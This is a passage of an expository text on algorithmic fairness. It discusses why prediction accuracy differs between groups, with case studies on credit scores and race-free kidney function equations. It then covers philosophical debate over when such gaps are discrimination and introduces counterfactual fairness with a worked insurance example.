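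In the book review study, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 Goodreads reviews. The protected attribute was the sex of the book's author, and only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted limits were nearly identical, at 0.0011 and 0.0013. Limits this low imply that a model could predict ratings almost perfectly from the text, which is hard to believe when "enjoyable" means three stars to one reader and four to another, so they are weak evidence that no variable was missing for one group in particular. A more convincing test held the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raised the number for books by women to match. The error for books by women then fell well below the error for books by men. The gap therefore probably came from unbalanced sampling, and equal numbers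 overcorrected it. Increasing the number of words the model could use reduced the error for both groups but not the gap.

### What better data would do in consumer credit

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, made a similar diagnosis of US credit scores with a much larger sample. They linked the credit reports of 50 million consumers to property records and marketing data, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They measured how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so they checked whether each applicant, approved or not, fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years.

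The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays as safer than a randomly chosen person who defaults. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

To see whether better modeling would help, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, with up to 219 variables from each credit report. They fitted a separate model for each group, in case the groups followed different patterns. They also reweighted the training data so that each group counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap in AUC much. The separate models used nearly the same variables in nearly the same way, which suggests that what predicted default differed little between groups.

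The credit reports themselves were less informative for the disadvantaged groups. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine kinds by length of credit history, past defaults and whether the applicant had a mortgage. The gap in AUC between minority and other applicants was 0.054, of which 0.025 arose because minority applicants more often had the less informative kinds of file. By this rough calculation, differences in files explained 46% to 53% of the gaps.

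The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. This might have been because disadvantaged borrowers use payday lenders, who often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but the gap didn't narrow when Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records to the models. Another possibility is that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, so a first default depends more on later events, such as a job loss. If so, some of the missing information doesn't exist yet when the lender decides.

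Blattner and Nelson also estimated how much the gap harms borrowers. In their model, a lender sees a credit score and a second signal representing everything else it knows. Each equals the applicant's true risk plus a random error. The researchers estimated how much lenders know overall by comparing the default rates of average and borderline borrowers. Banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending in poorer areas, and the defaults on those extra loans show how risky borderline borrowers are. If lenders knew very little, borderline borrowers would default about as often as average ones.

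By this estimate, the random error in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. If the scores were equally precise, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise from about 35% by 8 percentage points, which is about half of the gap. For low-income applicants it would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores would also identify some bad risks whom lenders now approve.

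These estimates of what precise scores would be worth assume competitive lenders and normally distributed errors. They don't identify a variable that would make the scores precise, and the one new source that Blattner and Nelson tried, payday loans, did not help. Borrowers build a credit file mainly by borrowing, so people whom lenders reject will continue to have thin files. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggested that lenders could approve some applicants with fairly low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. Lenders would pay for that information through losses on the loans that fail.

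### A new variable can widen the gap

Extra information never makes the best possible predictor worse for either group, but it can help one group more than the other. For example, the hospital described earlier, which knows only a patient's marker X and group, might start to record W, a genetic test that researchers developed by studying group 0. Among the 2,400 group 0 patients without the marker, W identifies 300 whose risk of death is 80%, and the other 2,100 have no risk. In group 1, W is unrelated to death.

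| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss, X only | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Zero-one loss, X and W | 4.4% | 25% | 20.6 points |
| Mean squared error, X only | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Mean squared error, X and W | 0.0375 | 0.18 | 0.1425 |

In general, the best predictor's mean squared error in group *a* falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}\big(P(Y=1\mid X,W,A=a)\,\big|\,X,A=a\big)\,\big|\,A=a\big],$$

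which measures how far W spreads out the risks of people who looked alike before. For group 0 this is 0.75 × 0.07 = 0.0525, and for group 1 it is zero. The gap narrows only if the fall is larger in the worse-predicted group.

Using W can hurt group 1 even though predictions for that group are as good as before. Suppose the hospital has 1,600 places in a monitoring program and gives them to the patients at highest risk. Without W, the places go to the 800 carriers of the marker in each group. With W, the 300 newly identified group 0 patients, at 80% risk, take priority over group 1's carriers, at 60%, so group 1 loses 300 places. The program then reaches more of the patients who will die, so the hospital may still have good reason to use W. But a hospital that wants to narrow the gap should estimate a variable's value separately for each group, ideally on a small sample, before paying to collect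 it for everyone.

### Group membership as a stand-in

When nobody can measure U, the model can use group membership in its place. As the length-of-stay example showed, this corrects for a difference between groups in average U but not in its spread, because group membership can't distinguish between patients in the same group.

Many designers do the opposite and withhold group membership, and sometimes data correlated with it, in the name of fairness. Reich proves a theorem that limits what this can achieve. Consider lending, where Y = 1 means that the borrower repays, and take two groups with different repayment rates. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay whom the lender approves. For each group,

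$$\text{true positive rate} = \text{PPV}\times\frac{\text{approval rate}}{\text{repayment rate}},$$

where PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay. For the group with the lower repayment rate to have an equal or higher true positive rate, it needs a higher PPV or a higher ratio of approvals to repayers. Reich concludes that at least one of two conditions must hold whenever prediction is imperfect. Either the group makes up a larger share of approvals than of repayers, or the lender's decisions must be more accurate for that group than for the other.

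The theorem covers every prediction rule, including those that ignore group membership. Withholding data makes predictions less accurate, so it does not help meet the second condition. It may not meet the first condition either, because permitted variables such as income and debt often track the difference between the groups. In Reich's model, those variables account for the whole difference in average ability, so hiding group membership changes nothing. Withholding every variable would equalize approval rates, but only by making approval random.

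Reich recommends collecting more data on the disadvantaged group, a policy called "affirmative information", and compares it with affirmative action using the census survey. About 93% of the better-educated group paid their bills, against 89% of the less-educated group. Under affirmative action, the lender lowered the cutoff for less-educated applicants until the two groups' true positive rates matched. Under affirmative information, the lender kept one cutoff but scored less-educated applicants with many more variables, including food security, family structure and use of social programs. The mean squared error of their scores fell from 0.098 to 0.092.

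A larger share of loans was repaid under affirmative information at every cutoff. Before the lender adjusted its cutoffs, affirmative action raised the less-educated group's true positive rate more at many of them. But a lender that has to accept riskier loans has an incentive to raise its cutoffs for everyone. Once Reich allowed for this, both groups had higher true positive rates under affirmative information, except where wrongly approving a borrower cost the lender very little.

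That exception arises because better information can also lower some people's estimated risk below a low cutoff. If the hospital monitored everyone with a risk above 15% and knew only X, it would monitor all of group 1, since the two apparent risks are 60% and 20%. If it also recorded U, it would stop monitoring the 2,400 of these patients whose risk was only 10%, and 240 of them would die. The better predictions would therefore raise the false negative rate from zero to 25%.

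The improvement in Reich's experiment was also modest for the amount of information involved, at about 6% of the squared error. It required the lender to ask poorer applicants about hunger and welfare without asking better-educated applicants similar questions.

Withholding group data can also distort judgments about institutions. In July 2025 US officials stopped collecting some race and ethnicity information about Medicare patients, which removed it from the calculation of dialysis centers' mortality ratings. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), this could make thousands of centers appear better or worse even if their care has not changed. An agency that stops recording group membership also can no longer compute the error gap between groups.

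### Race in kidney function equations

Doctors have argued for years over using race as a stand-in for unmeasured variables when estimating kidney function. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Doctors can measure it by injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, but this takes hours, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Muscle produces creatinine, so a muscular person with healthy kidneys can have the same creatinine level as a slighter person whose kidneys are failing. Muscle mass is therefore an unmeasured predictive variable, as are diet and several other influences on creatinine.

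A 1999 equation for estimating GFR, a measure of kidney function, included a term for Black patients. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that its developers justified the term by stating that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons", and calls this a misconception without evidence. The term raised estimated GFR by the same proportion for every Black patient, regardless of how muscular they were. The widely used 2009 equation kept a race term. Physician's Weekly reported that, in a validation sample, this equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 milliliters per minute (adjusted for body size) in Black patients and 0.5 in others.

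An eGFR that is too high makes the kidneys look healthier than they are. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* describes the resulting concern that race-based equations delayed Black patients' referral to specialists and for transplants. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a task force set up by two US medical societies in 2020 recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new creatinine equation fitted without race.

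The new equation underestimates GFR in Black patients and overestimates it in others, as one would expect when a model omits group membership and the groups' averages differ. Estimates that are too low can also do harm, because doctors use GFR to set drug doses. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black cancer patients and ten drugs. The number of patients who would be ineligible for a drug or get an adjusted dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug, when the race term was deleted from the 2009 equation. Deleting the term lowers Black patients' estimates more than the refitted 2021 equation does.

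The review *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European laboratory medicine federation still supports the 2009 equation, without the separate value for Black patients. A multiethnic European study, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, found that switching to the 2021 equation raised the prevalence of kidney disease among participants of African descent without improving overall diagnostic accuracy.

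The change is still incomplete in the United States. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools, but McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new kidney equation unevenly. In June 2026, pharmacy organizations working with the National Kidney Foundation (2026) called for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for medication decisions. Plaintiffs in a proposed class action claim that the organization that runs the US transplant network prolonged Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment. The network is seeking dismissal, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

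Measuring another variable avoids much of this dispute. Cystatin C is a blood protein that also indicates kidney function but depends less on muscle. *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race* (2021) reports equations developed with data from 5,352 people, about 40% of them Black. Race-free equations that used both substances were more accurate than those that used either one alone, and their errors differed less between Black and other participants. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled results from earlier studies and found that equations using cystatin C alone were off by an average of 0.5 units in Black participants and 0.1 in others. Estimates from creatinine equations ranged from 9.0 units too high to 12.3 too low in Black participants, depending on the equation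 and the study.

The most recent large test from England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (Lamb, Barratt and colleagues, 2026), measured GFR directly in 1,167 adults with moderate kidney disease and compared the results with estimated GFR.

| Equation | Estimates within 30% of measured GFR | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, creatinine, with race term | 90.2% | 8.8 |
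| 2021, creatinine, no race term | 88.0% | 9.0 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C, no race term | 94.9% | 7.1 |

Adding cystatin C made far more difference than the choice between the two creatinine equations, but the sample was 87% white, so the race term could matter for few people. Lamb and colleagues found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black participants than for white ones, but they found no evidence of such a gap for any equation that included cystatin C. With only 60 Black participants, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

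A cystatin C test costs about £3.80, against £0.43 for creatinine. Laboratories in east Kent carry out about 1.3 creatinine tests a year for every resident, so adding cystatin C to all of them would cost about £5 per resident per year. Cystatin C measurements also contain errors. The test Lamb and colleagues first used gave readings that were too high, and only 72.5% of the estimates based on cystatin C alone were within 30% of measured GFR. After they recalibrated the readings against another manufacturer's test, 89.5% were. Most hospital laboratories cannot make that correction.

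## When is unequal accuracy discrimination?

Finding the source of an error gap tells a hospital how to narrow it, but not whether the gap wrongs anyone. Chen and colleagues assumed that it does. Spelled out, the inference from gap to wrong has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's errors harm the people it misjudges.
2. The members of one group bear more of those errors than the members of another.
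3. Nothing relevant justifies the difference.
4. So whoever uses the model wrongs the members of the worse-served group.

A wrong is discrimination only if it has something to do with group membership. Hedden (2021) suggests a causal reading in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, on which someone treats a person unfairly in virtue of a trait only if the trait causes or explains the treatment. Many legal systems also apply the word "discrimination" to practices that burden one group disproportionately without adequate justification, regardless of intent. Scholars disagree over whether such "disparate impact" is really discrimination or is objectionable for other reasons.

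### Whether the errors do harm

An error in a score usually harms a patient only if somebody acts on the score. In the earlier example, the hospital's scores were 90% and 10% in group 0 and 60% and 20% in group 1. If the hospital monitored everyone with a score above 5%, it would monitor all 6,400 patients. The two groups' mean squared errors would still differ by 0.09, but the difference would not affect anyone's care.

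The size of the harm also depends on how people use the score. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson that courts respond to high risk with support instead of jail. A higher false positive rate among Black defendants would then matter less. When equal error rates aren't possible, Hellman suggests trying to equalize the burden of the errors.

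Some philosophers think that a prediction can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club when a woman took him for staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Philosophers have used this case to argue that her belief was itself objectionable, apart from what she did. Similarly, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that if a model performs worse for a systematically disadvantaged group, that can be grounds for moral criticism whatever the downstream effects. Such criticism is easier to accept when it concerns a person's belief about a dinner host than when it concerns a prediction in a database that nobody reads.

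### Which group bears more of them

It is hard to measure who bears the errors, because every rate depends on who is counted in the denominator. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a fallible teacher grading papers from two sections of a course, where every paper deserves either an A or a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
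|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that should have been As | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that got a B (false positive rate) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that A students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, since the teacher would have graded him by the same standard and a B there is just as likely to be wrong. He can complain about the mistake, but not that the teacher was unfair to section 2.

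Long argues more generally that if a gap in some measure gives a group's members no reason to prefer belonging to the other group, they have no complaint of unfairness based on that gap. He concludes that if nobody has such a complaint, the gap isn't enough to make the procedure unfair to the group. Suppose the teacher instead grades section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs, of which 3 are wrong. Section 1's false positive rate is now 15%, still far below section 2's 40%. Yet Filbert should prefer section 2, because 20% of Bs are wrong there, compared with 25% in section 1.

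Equalizing false positive rates can also lead to strange recommendations. The teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1, and Long sees no fairness reason to do either. Or suppose a government gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had a higher rate of rearrest, so equalizing false positive rates would require a higher cutoff for them, and fewer of them would get the money.

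Long thinks equal false positive rates seem fair because people confuse cases where the decision-maker knows who qualifies with cases where the decision-maker doesn't. If the organizer of a caving trip knows which 150 people are short enough to go but has room for only 120, a fair lottery gives each of them, man or woman, the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. But an organizer may have to guess people's heights from the length of their strides, and a court never knows in advance which defendants are safe to release, so neither can hold a lottery among only the people who qualify.

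The example leaves open whether other accuracy gaps are discriminatory. Long's numbers also imply that 2 of the 20 As in section 1 are wrong, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2. In total, the teacher misgrades 4 of the 30 papers in section 1 and 8 of the 30 in section 2. Something about the papers in section 2 makes them harder to grade, and Filbert's complaint fails only because his own paper would be no easier to grade in section 1.

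Long's own standard concerns thresholds. Give each of the four possible results a value (TP and TN for the correct decisions, FP and FN for the errors). Acting is then better than not acting when the risk is above

$$p^* = \frac{TN-FP}{(TN-FP)+(TP-FN)}.$$

If correct decisions count as 0, an unnecessary check as −1 and a missed death as −3, the threshold for checking is a 1/4 risk of death. Different thresholds can be justified when errors harm one group more than another, as when detention does more damage in Black communities, but not by a difference in base rates. Miscalibration changes the threshold without anyone noticing. If a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with an 8 is detaining Black defendants at a lower risk of rearrest, and their detention is twice as likely to be needless.

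Some of the gaps caused by unmeasured variables are therefore unfair by Long's standard, because a model that leaves out group membership can be miscalibrated. Adding group membership can fix that, but the gap caused by the missing variable's spread remains. A group 1 patient flagged at 60% risk has a 40% chance of being a false alarm, compared with 10% for a flagged patient in group 0. The hospital treats her like anyone else with a 60% risk, so Long would not say it gives her interests too little weight. But Long grants that people can object to a procedure that exposes them to more risk of error than necessary, or that was chosen to make their group worse off. Whether she has a complaint then depends on whether the hospital could have known more.

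### Coins of known bias

Hedden challenges the premise that nothing relevant justifies the difference. He imagines people who are each given a biased coin at random and then assigned at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as its score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

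| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Zero-one loss | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Mean squared error | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With coins of 90% and 10% in room A, half of each, the zero-one losses would be 10% and 40%.

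No one could predict these tosses better. The predictor doesn't use room membership or anything related to it, and nobody has wronged the people in room B. Yet it fails ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collects, including equal error rates and equal overall accuracy, and satisfies only calibration within groups. It fails them because room B has more people whose coins are close to even. The impossibility result doesn't explain the failures, since the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

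Hedden acknowledges that his rooms differ from race and sex. People have not been oppressed for being in room B, and the room has no effect on the coin, whereas race and sex affect both how people behave and which of their characteristics end up in a model. In the chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that race and gender can limit people's access to jobs, education, credit and housing all at once. Hedden also accepts that real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar risks than his rooms do, and that an error gap may still be evidence of unfairness.

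One reply is to reject the analogy between people and coins. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), which summarizes a paper Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, argues that morally distinct types of predictions call for different fairness constraints. The numbers certainly come from different sources, since a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a patient's risk score comes from the records of other patients who resemble her.

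### If physics fixes every toss

The speed, spin and height of a coin toss could fully determine how the coin lands, in which case the predictor's errors come from variables that nobody measured. Hedden's argument still mostly holds. He suggests reading the probabilities as those that a reasonable person who understood the algorithm would assign, and he replaces the coins with ordinary behavior such as defaulting on a loan. Even if people's characteristics are the product of injustice, a gap between the rooms is not unfair to anyone in virtue of their room, as long as people are then sorted into the rooms at random.

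Still, the error is no longer the lowest anyone could achieve, which reopens a question that the labeled coins settled. Suppose that all the coins are fair and a camera in each room films the tosses. The camera in room A is new, and its film lets the predictor call 90% of the tosses correctly. The camera in room B is old, and its film allows only 60%. The error rates are 10% and 40%, as in the starker version of Hedden's rooms. The predictor is calibrated in both rooms and makes the best possible use of its film.

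But the people in room B can now ask who put the old camera there, and by Long's test they have a complaint, because each of them would have received a better prediction in room A. They had no such complaint in Hedden's original example, because a person with a 60% coin would still have a 60% coin in room A. On Hedden's causal reading, too, being in room B now explains the worse prediction. Whether the outcome is determined therefore matters less than why one group's determinants were not recorded.

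A disease may be harder to predict in one group of patients because its course varies more in that group, or because researchers developed the standard tests on people from other groups.

### Error rates as a warning

Hellman gives a qualified defense of the moral relevance of error rates. She argues that calibration concerns what a judge should *believe* about a defendant with a given score, while fairness is mostly about what to *do*. It would plainly be racial discrimination if juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. The same rules could be stated as a balance of errors, as in William Blackstone's maxim that letting ten guilty people escape is better than making one innocent person suffer. If a court accepts ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction for white defendants but fewer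 for Black ones, it seems to care less about avoiding wrongful convictions of Black people. Hellman therefore proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, which she calls error ratio parity.

She also explains why the comparison can mislead. A ratio for a whole group covers people about whom the evidence is strong as well as people about whom it is weak, so it doesn't show where the decision-maker set the threshold. The hospital in the worked example used a 50% threshold for everyone, but its ratio of false alarms to missed deaths was one to three in group 0 (80 to 240) and two to three in group 1 (320 to 480).

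Hellman argues that an unequal ratio gives the decision-maker a moral reason to check the data, because records about groups that have suffered discrimination are especially likely to be wrong. Arrests, for instance, reflect policing as well as crime. The disparity should also count in favor of spending money on better data. She rejects excusing a disparity by counting benefits to other members of the same group. If a test wrongly gives many well-prepared men a C, unprepared men who never took it may benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the test fair to the men who took it.

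However, the ratio is a poor way to detect missing variables. If the hospital made 160 false alarms and missed 480 deaths in group 1, it would make twice as many errors of each kind as in group 0, but the ratio would still be one to three. Hellman's reasons for checking the data apply at least as well when the overall error rates differ.

Long, Hedden and Hellman disagree less about error gaps than they first appear to. Long and Hedden accept that a gap can be evidence of unfairness, and Hellman denies that a gap is unfair in itself. The strength of that evidence depends on how often gaps have innocent explanations. The three disagree more about calibration. Long requires it once decision-makers have chosen appropriate thresholds, Hedden thinks it is probably required, and Hellman considers it ill-suited as a measure of fair treatment.

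### What explains a gap

Pfohl and colleagues systematically answer this question for the case where the data represent the population and the model is as good as possible. They draw four simple causal graphs. In two of them, the covariates cause the outcome, as smoking causes disease.

- **Covariate shift**: the covariates have different distributions in the two groups, but the same covariates imply the same risk in both.
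- **Outcome shift**: the covariates have the same distribution, but an unobserved cause of the outcome is distributed differently, so the same covariates imply different risks.

In the other two, the outcome causes the covariates, as a disease causes symptoms.

- **Label shift**: the outcome is more common in one group, but it produces the same covariates in both.
- **Presentation shift**: the outcome is equally common, but it shows itself differently in the covariates.

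They also combine the mechanisms. The best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of these graphs, though performance may happen to be equal on a particular measure.

A variable "explains" the gap, in their sense, if the model would perform equally well in both groups once the variable had the same distribution in each. The table shows which variable explains the gap for the best possible model.

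| Graph | Best model without group membership | Best model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | covariates, or the score | covariates, or the score |
| Outcome shift | none | the score |
| Label shift | the outcome | the score |
| Presentation shift | none | the score |

To test an explanation, an auditor takes the whole population and weights each person by the probability that someone with their value of the variable belongs to group *a*. This gives the population the same mix as the group. The average performance in the weighted population is *M*ₐ, and the test statistic is

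$$T_a = \text{(average performance in group } a) - M_a.$$

If the variable explains the gap, *T*ₐ should be zero apart from chance.

In the first of the two earlier worked examples, the hospital's patients scored either 10% or 60%, and the zero-one loss was 16% in group 0 and 22% in group 1. The model errs on 10% of low scorers and 40% of high scorers in both groups, but 40% of group 1 had the higher score, compared with 20% of group 0. Weighting everyone to match group 1's mix of scores gives a loss of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%, so *T*₁ is zero and the mix of scores explains the whole gap.

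In the second hospital, a quarter of each group carried the marker X, so weighting by X changes nothing. *M*₁ is the average for all patients, 17.5%, and *T*₁ is 25% − 17.5% = 7.5 percentage points. The marker doesn't explain the gap, because its relation to risk differs between the groups. This is outcome shift, and the unobserved cause is the missing variable U.

A score can explain a gap without justifying it. In the second hospital, weighting by the score would reduce *T*₁ to zero, even though nobody had recorded U. The scores in group 1 lie closer to the middle because U is missing, and the calculation takes them as given. Pfohl and colleagues' general result, that the best score using group membership always explains the gap, also takes the scores as given.

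The test has two more practical limits. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership passes the test for the covariates, however badly it fits, so a model trained on too few group 1 patients would also pass. A model also passes if the groups have hardly any covariate values in common, because there is almost nothing to compare. Hedden's rooms are an extreme case, as no label appears in both. An auditor who weighted by the label would get zero whether or not "60%" meant the same thing in each room, though Hedden can stipulate that it does.

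Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with two groups and a single covariate, using 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. In the outcome shift setting, a higher value of the covariate raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other. Adding group membership improved predictions in every setting except covariate shift and a variant in which the groups' covariates barely overlapped. The test statistics mostly matched those expected from the table.

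They then compared racial and ethnic groups in California census records from 2013–2018. In one task, models predicted which of about 950,000 workers earned more than $50,000. In the other, they predicted which of about 730,000 people aged 65 or under, with incomes below $30,000, had public health insurance. For income, adding group membership improved predictions only a little, and the covariates explained more of the differences in performance. For insurance, adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, and the covariates generally did not explain the differences.

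The insurance result suggests that race and ethnicity stand in for something the census covariates miss, but it does not identify the missing variable, and the true causal graph is unknown. In the income task, a model without group membership gave scores that did not match the outcome rates for the "Other" group of 8,910 people. Adding race and ethnicity as a covariate didn't fix this, but fitting a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the group was too small for the shared model to fit well.

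### A gap as such

Hedden's room example shows that an error gap is not wrong in itself. Lazar and Stone's theory doesn't contradict this, because it concerns systematically disadvantaged groups, and the people in room B are not such a group. Closing a gap also doesn't necessarily remove a wrong, since making group 0's scores less accurate would close it and help nobody. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang (2022) argues that most prominent statistical notions of fairness amount to equalizing some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice.

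### A gap that someone could cheaply have closed

When a gap in accuracy comes from noise, only a new variable can close it without making someone's predictions worse, so whether the gap is avoidable depends on what that variable would cost. Suppose recording U cost £3.80 per patient, the price of a cystatin C test. The hospital would pay £12,160 for the 3,200 patients in group 1 and make 480 fewer errors, which is about £25 per error avoided. Few hospitals could justify refusing to pay that if some of those errors are deaths the model failed to predict.

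The refusal might still not be discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparative complaints, that someone was not treated as well as others, from complaints that they were not treated as they should be. If a hospital neglects cheap tests for everybody, all its patients can complain of negligence. A comparative complaint needs evidence about the other group, for example that the hospital pays £100 to avoid each error in group 0 but will not pay £25 to avoid one in group 1, which is the case of the two cameras with prices added.

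Sometimes the easiest missing variable to add is group membership, which the developer may already have. Hellman gives the example of unstable housing, which may predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. A model that includes race can count housing only for the group in which it predicts reoffending. Many developers leave race out because they think US law forbids its use. Hellman argues that separate risk cutoffs by race would be unlawful, but that using race to decide which other variables count is at least plausibly allowed.

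Other gaps cannot be closed yet, as when a borrower's first default depends on a job loss that happens after the lender decides. Such a gap may still be a reason to change the decision, for instance by giving the score less weight, but the lender has not wronged anyone by failing to record a job loss that had not yet happened.

### A gap caused by earlier injustice

An unavoidable gap can still result from past injustice. Hellman describes a parole board that learns that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. Even if the statistic is accurate, a board that keeps these prisoners in prison longer because of it uses a wrong done to them as a reason to treat them worse. She calls this compounding injustice. Her other example is a risk model that relies on education, applied to Black defendants who left school early because their schools were worse.

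In both examples, injustice makes people riskier. Injustice can also make their risk harder to predict, as when past rejections by racist lenders have left people with thin credit files. Today's lender may have had no part in those rejections and may have no cheap way to improve the files. By Hellman's argument, it still has a reason to hesitate before relying on the scores.

Hedden would look for the remedy outside the model. He compares the problem to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city could exempt those drivers, but he thinks it would do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. Likewise, a government could leave an accurate model alone and pay reparations, reform the courts or change how officials act on scores. He admits that this may be politically impossible, and that a company selling risk scores usually can't do any of it. He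 thinks that in some of those cases there is good reason to modify or abandon a model that is itself fair.

The three situations can occur separately or together. Group 1's missing variable might be easy to record and missing for reasons that involve no injustice, for example because researchers happened to develop a test on group 0. Or it might be missing because of segregation and now impossible to measure. Readers can't distinguish the situations using an error table, because each depends on what caused the gap or what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

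## Counterfactual fairness: the definition and how it is computed

Whether a difference in error between groups wrongs anyone can depend on what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues use this counterfactual to judge whether a prediction is fair. Their criterion applies to each person individually and requires a causal model of how group membership affects the other variables the predictor uses.

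### The definition

A structural causal model consists of observed variables, background factors and equations. The observed variables are group membership A and the covariates X. The background factors, written U, are unobserved causes that none of the observed variables affects. (In the hospital example, U was a single missing variable. Here it covers all the background factors.) Each observed variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes, so a person's group and background factors together determine all of their covariates.

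A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for all covariate values *x*, groups *a* and *a′*, and predictions *y*,

$$P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \,\big|\, X=x, A=a\big) = P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \,\big|\, X=x, A=a\big).$$

The subscript A ← *a′* means that we set the group to *a′* and recalculate everything that depends on it. Both sides condition on the person's actual covariates and group, because those are the evidence about the person's background factors. On the right-hand side, the person's covariates would often change along with the group.

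The calculation follows three steps that Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. **Abduction**: infer the background factors U from the person's observed covariates and group.
2. **Action**: replace the person's group with the other one.
3. **Prediction**: keep U as inferred, use the equations to recompute every variable that group membership affects, and apply the predictor to the result.

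Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex in the second step. The definition assumes that the model specifies what would change.

### The red car

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one group like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents.

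Suppose A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, aggression U follows a standard normal distribution, the redness of the car is X = A + U, and the accident score is Y = U. The insurer observes A and X but not U. A linear regression of Y on X and A gives the prediction X − A, which equals U and so predicts the accident score exactly.

If the insurer leaves out A, hoping to be fair, it regresses Y on X alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, or 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the prediction is 0.8(X − 0.5). Applying the three steps to a group 1 driver with a redness of 1.5 shows the effect of leaving out A.

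| | As a member of group 1 (actual) | As a member of group 0 (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression U | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Redness X | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction from X alone | 0.8 | 0 |
| Prediction from X and A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the insurer uses X alone, any two equally aggressive drivers from different groups get predictions 0.8 apart. Its average prediction is 0.4 for group 1 and −0.4 for group 0, although both groups have an average accident score of 0. Omitting the protected attribute creates this unfairness. It also raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.2 in both groups, so the groups do not differ on that measure.

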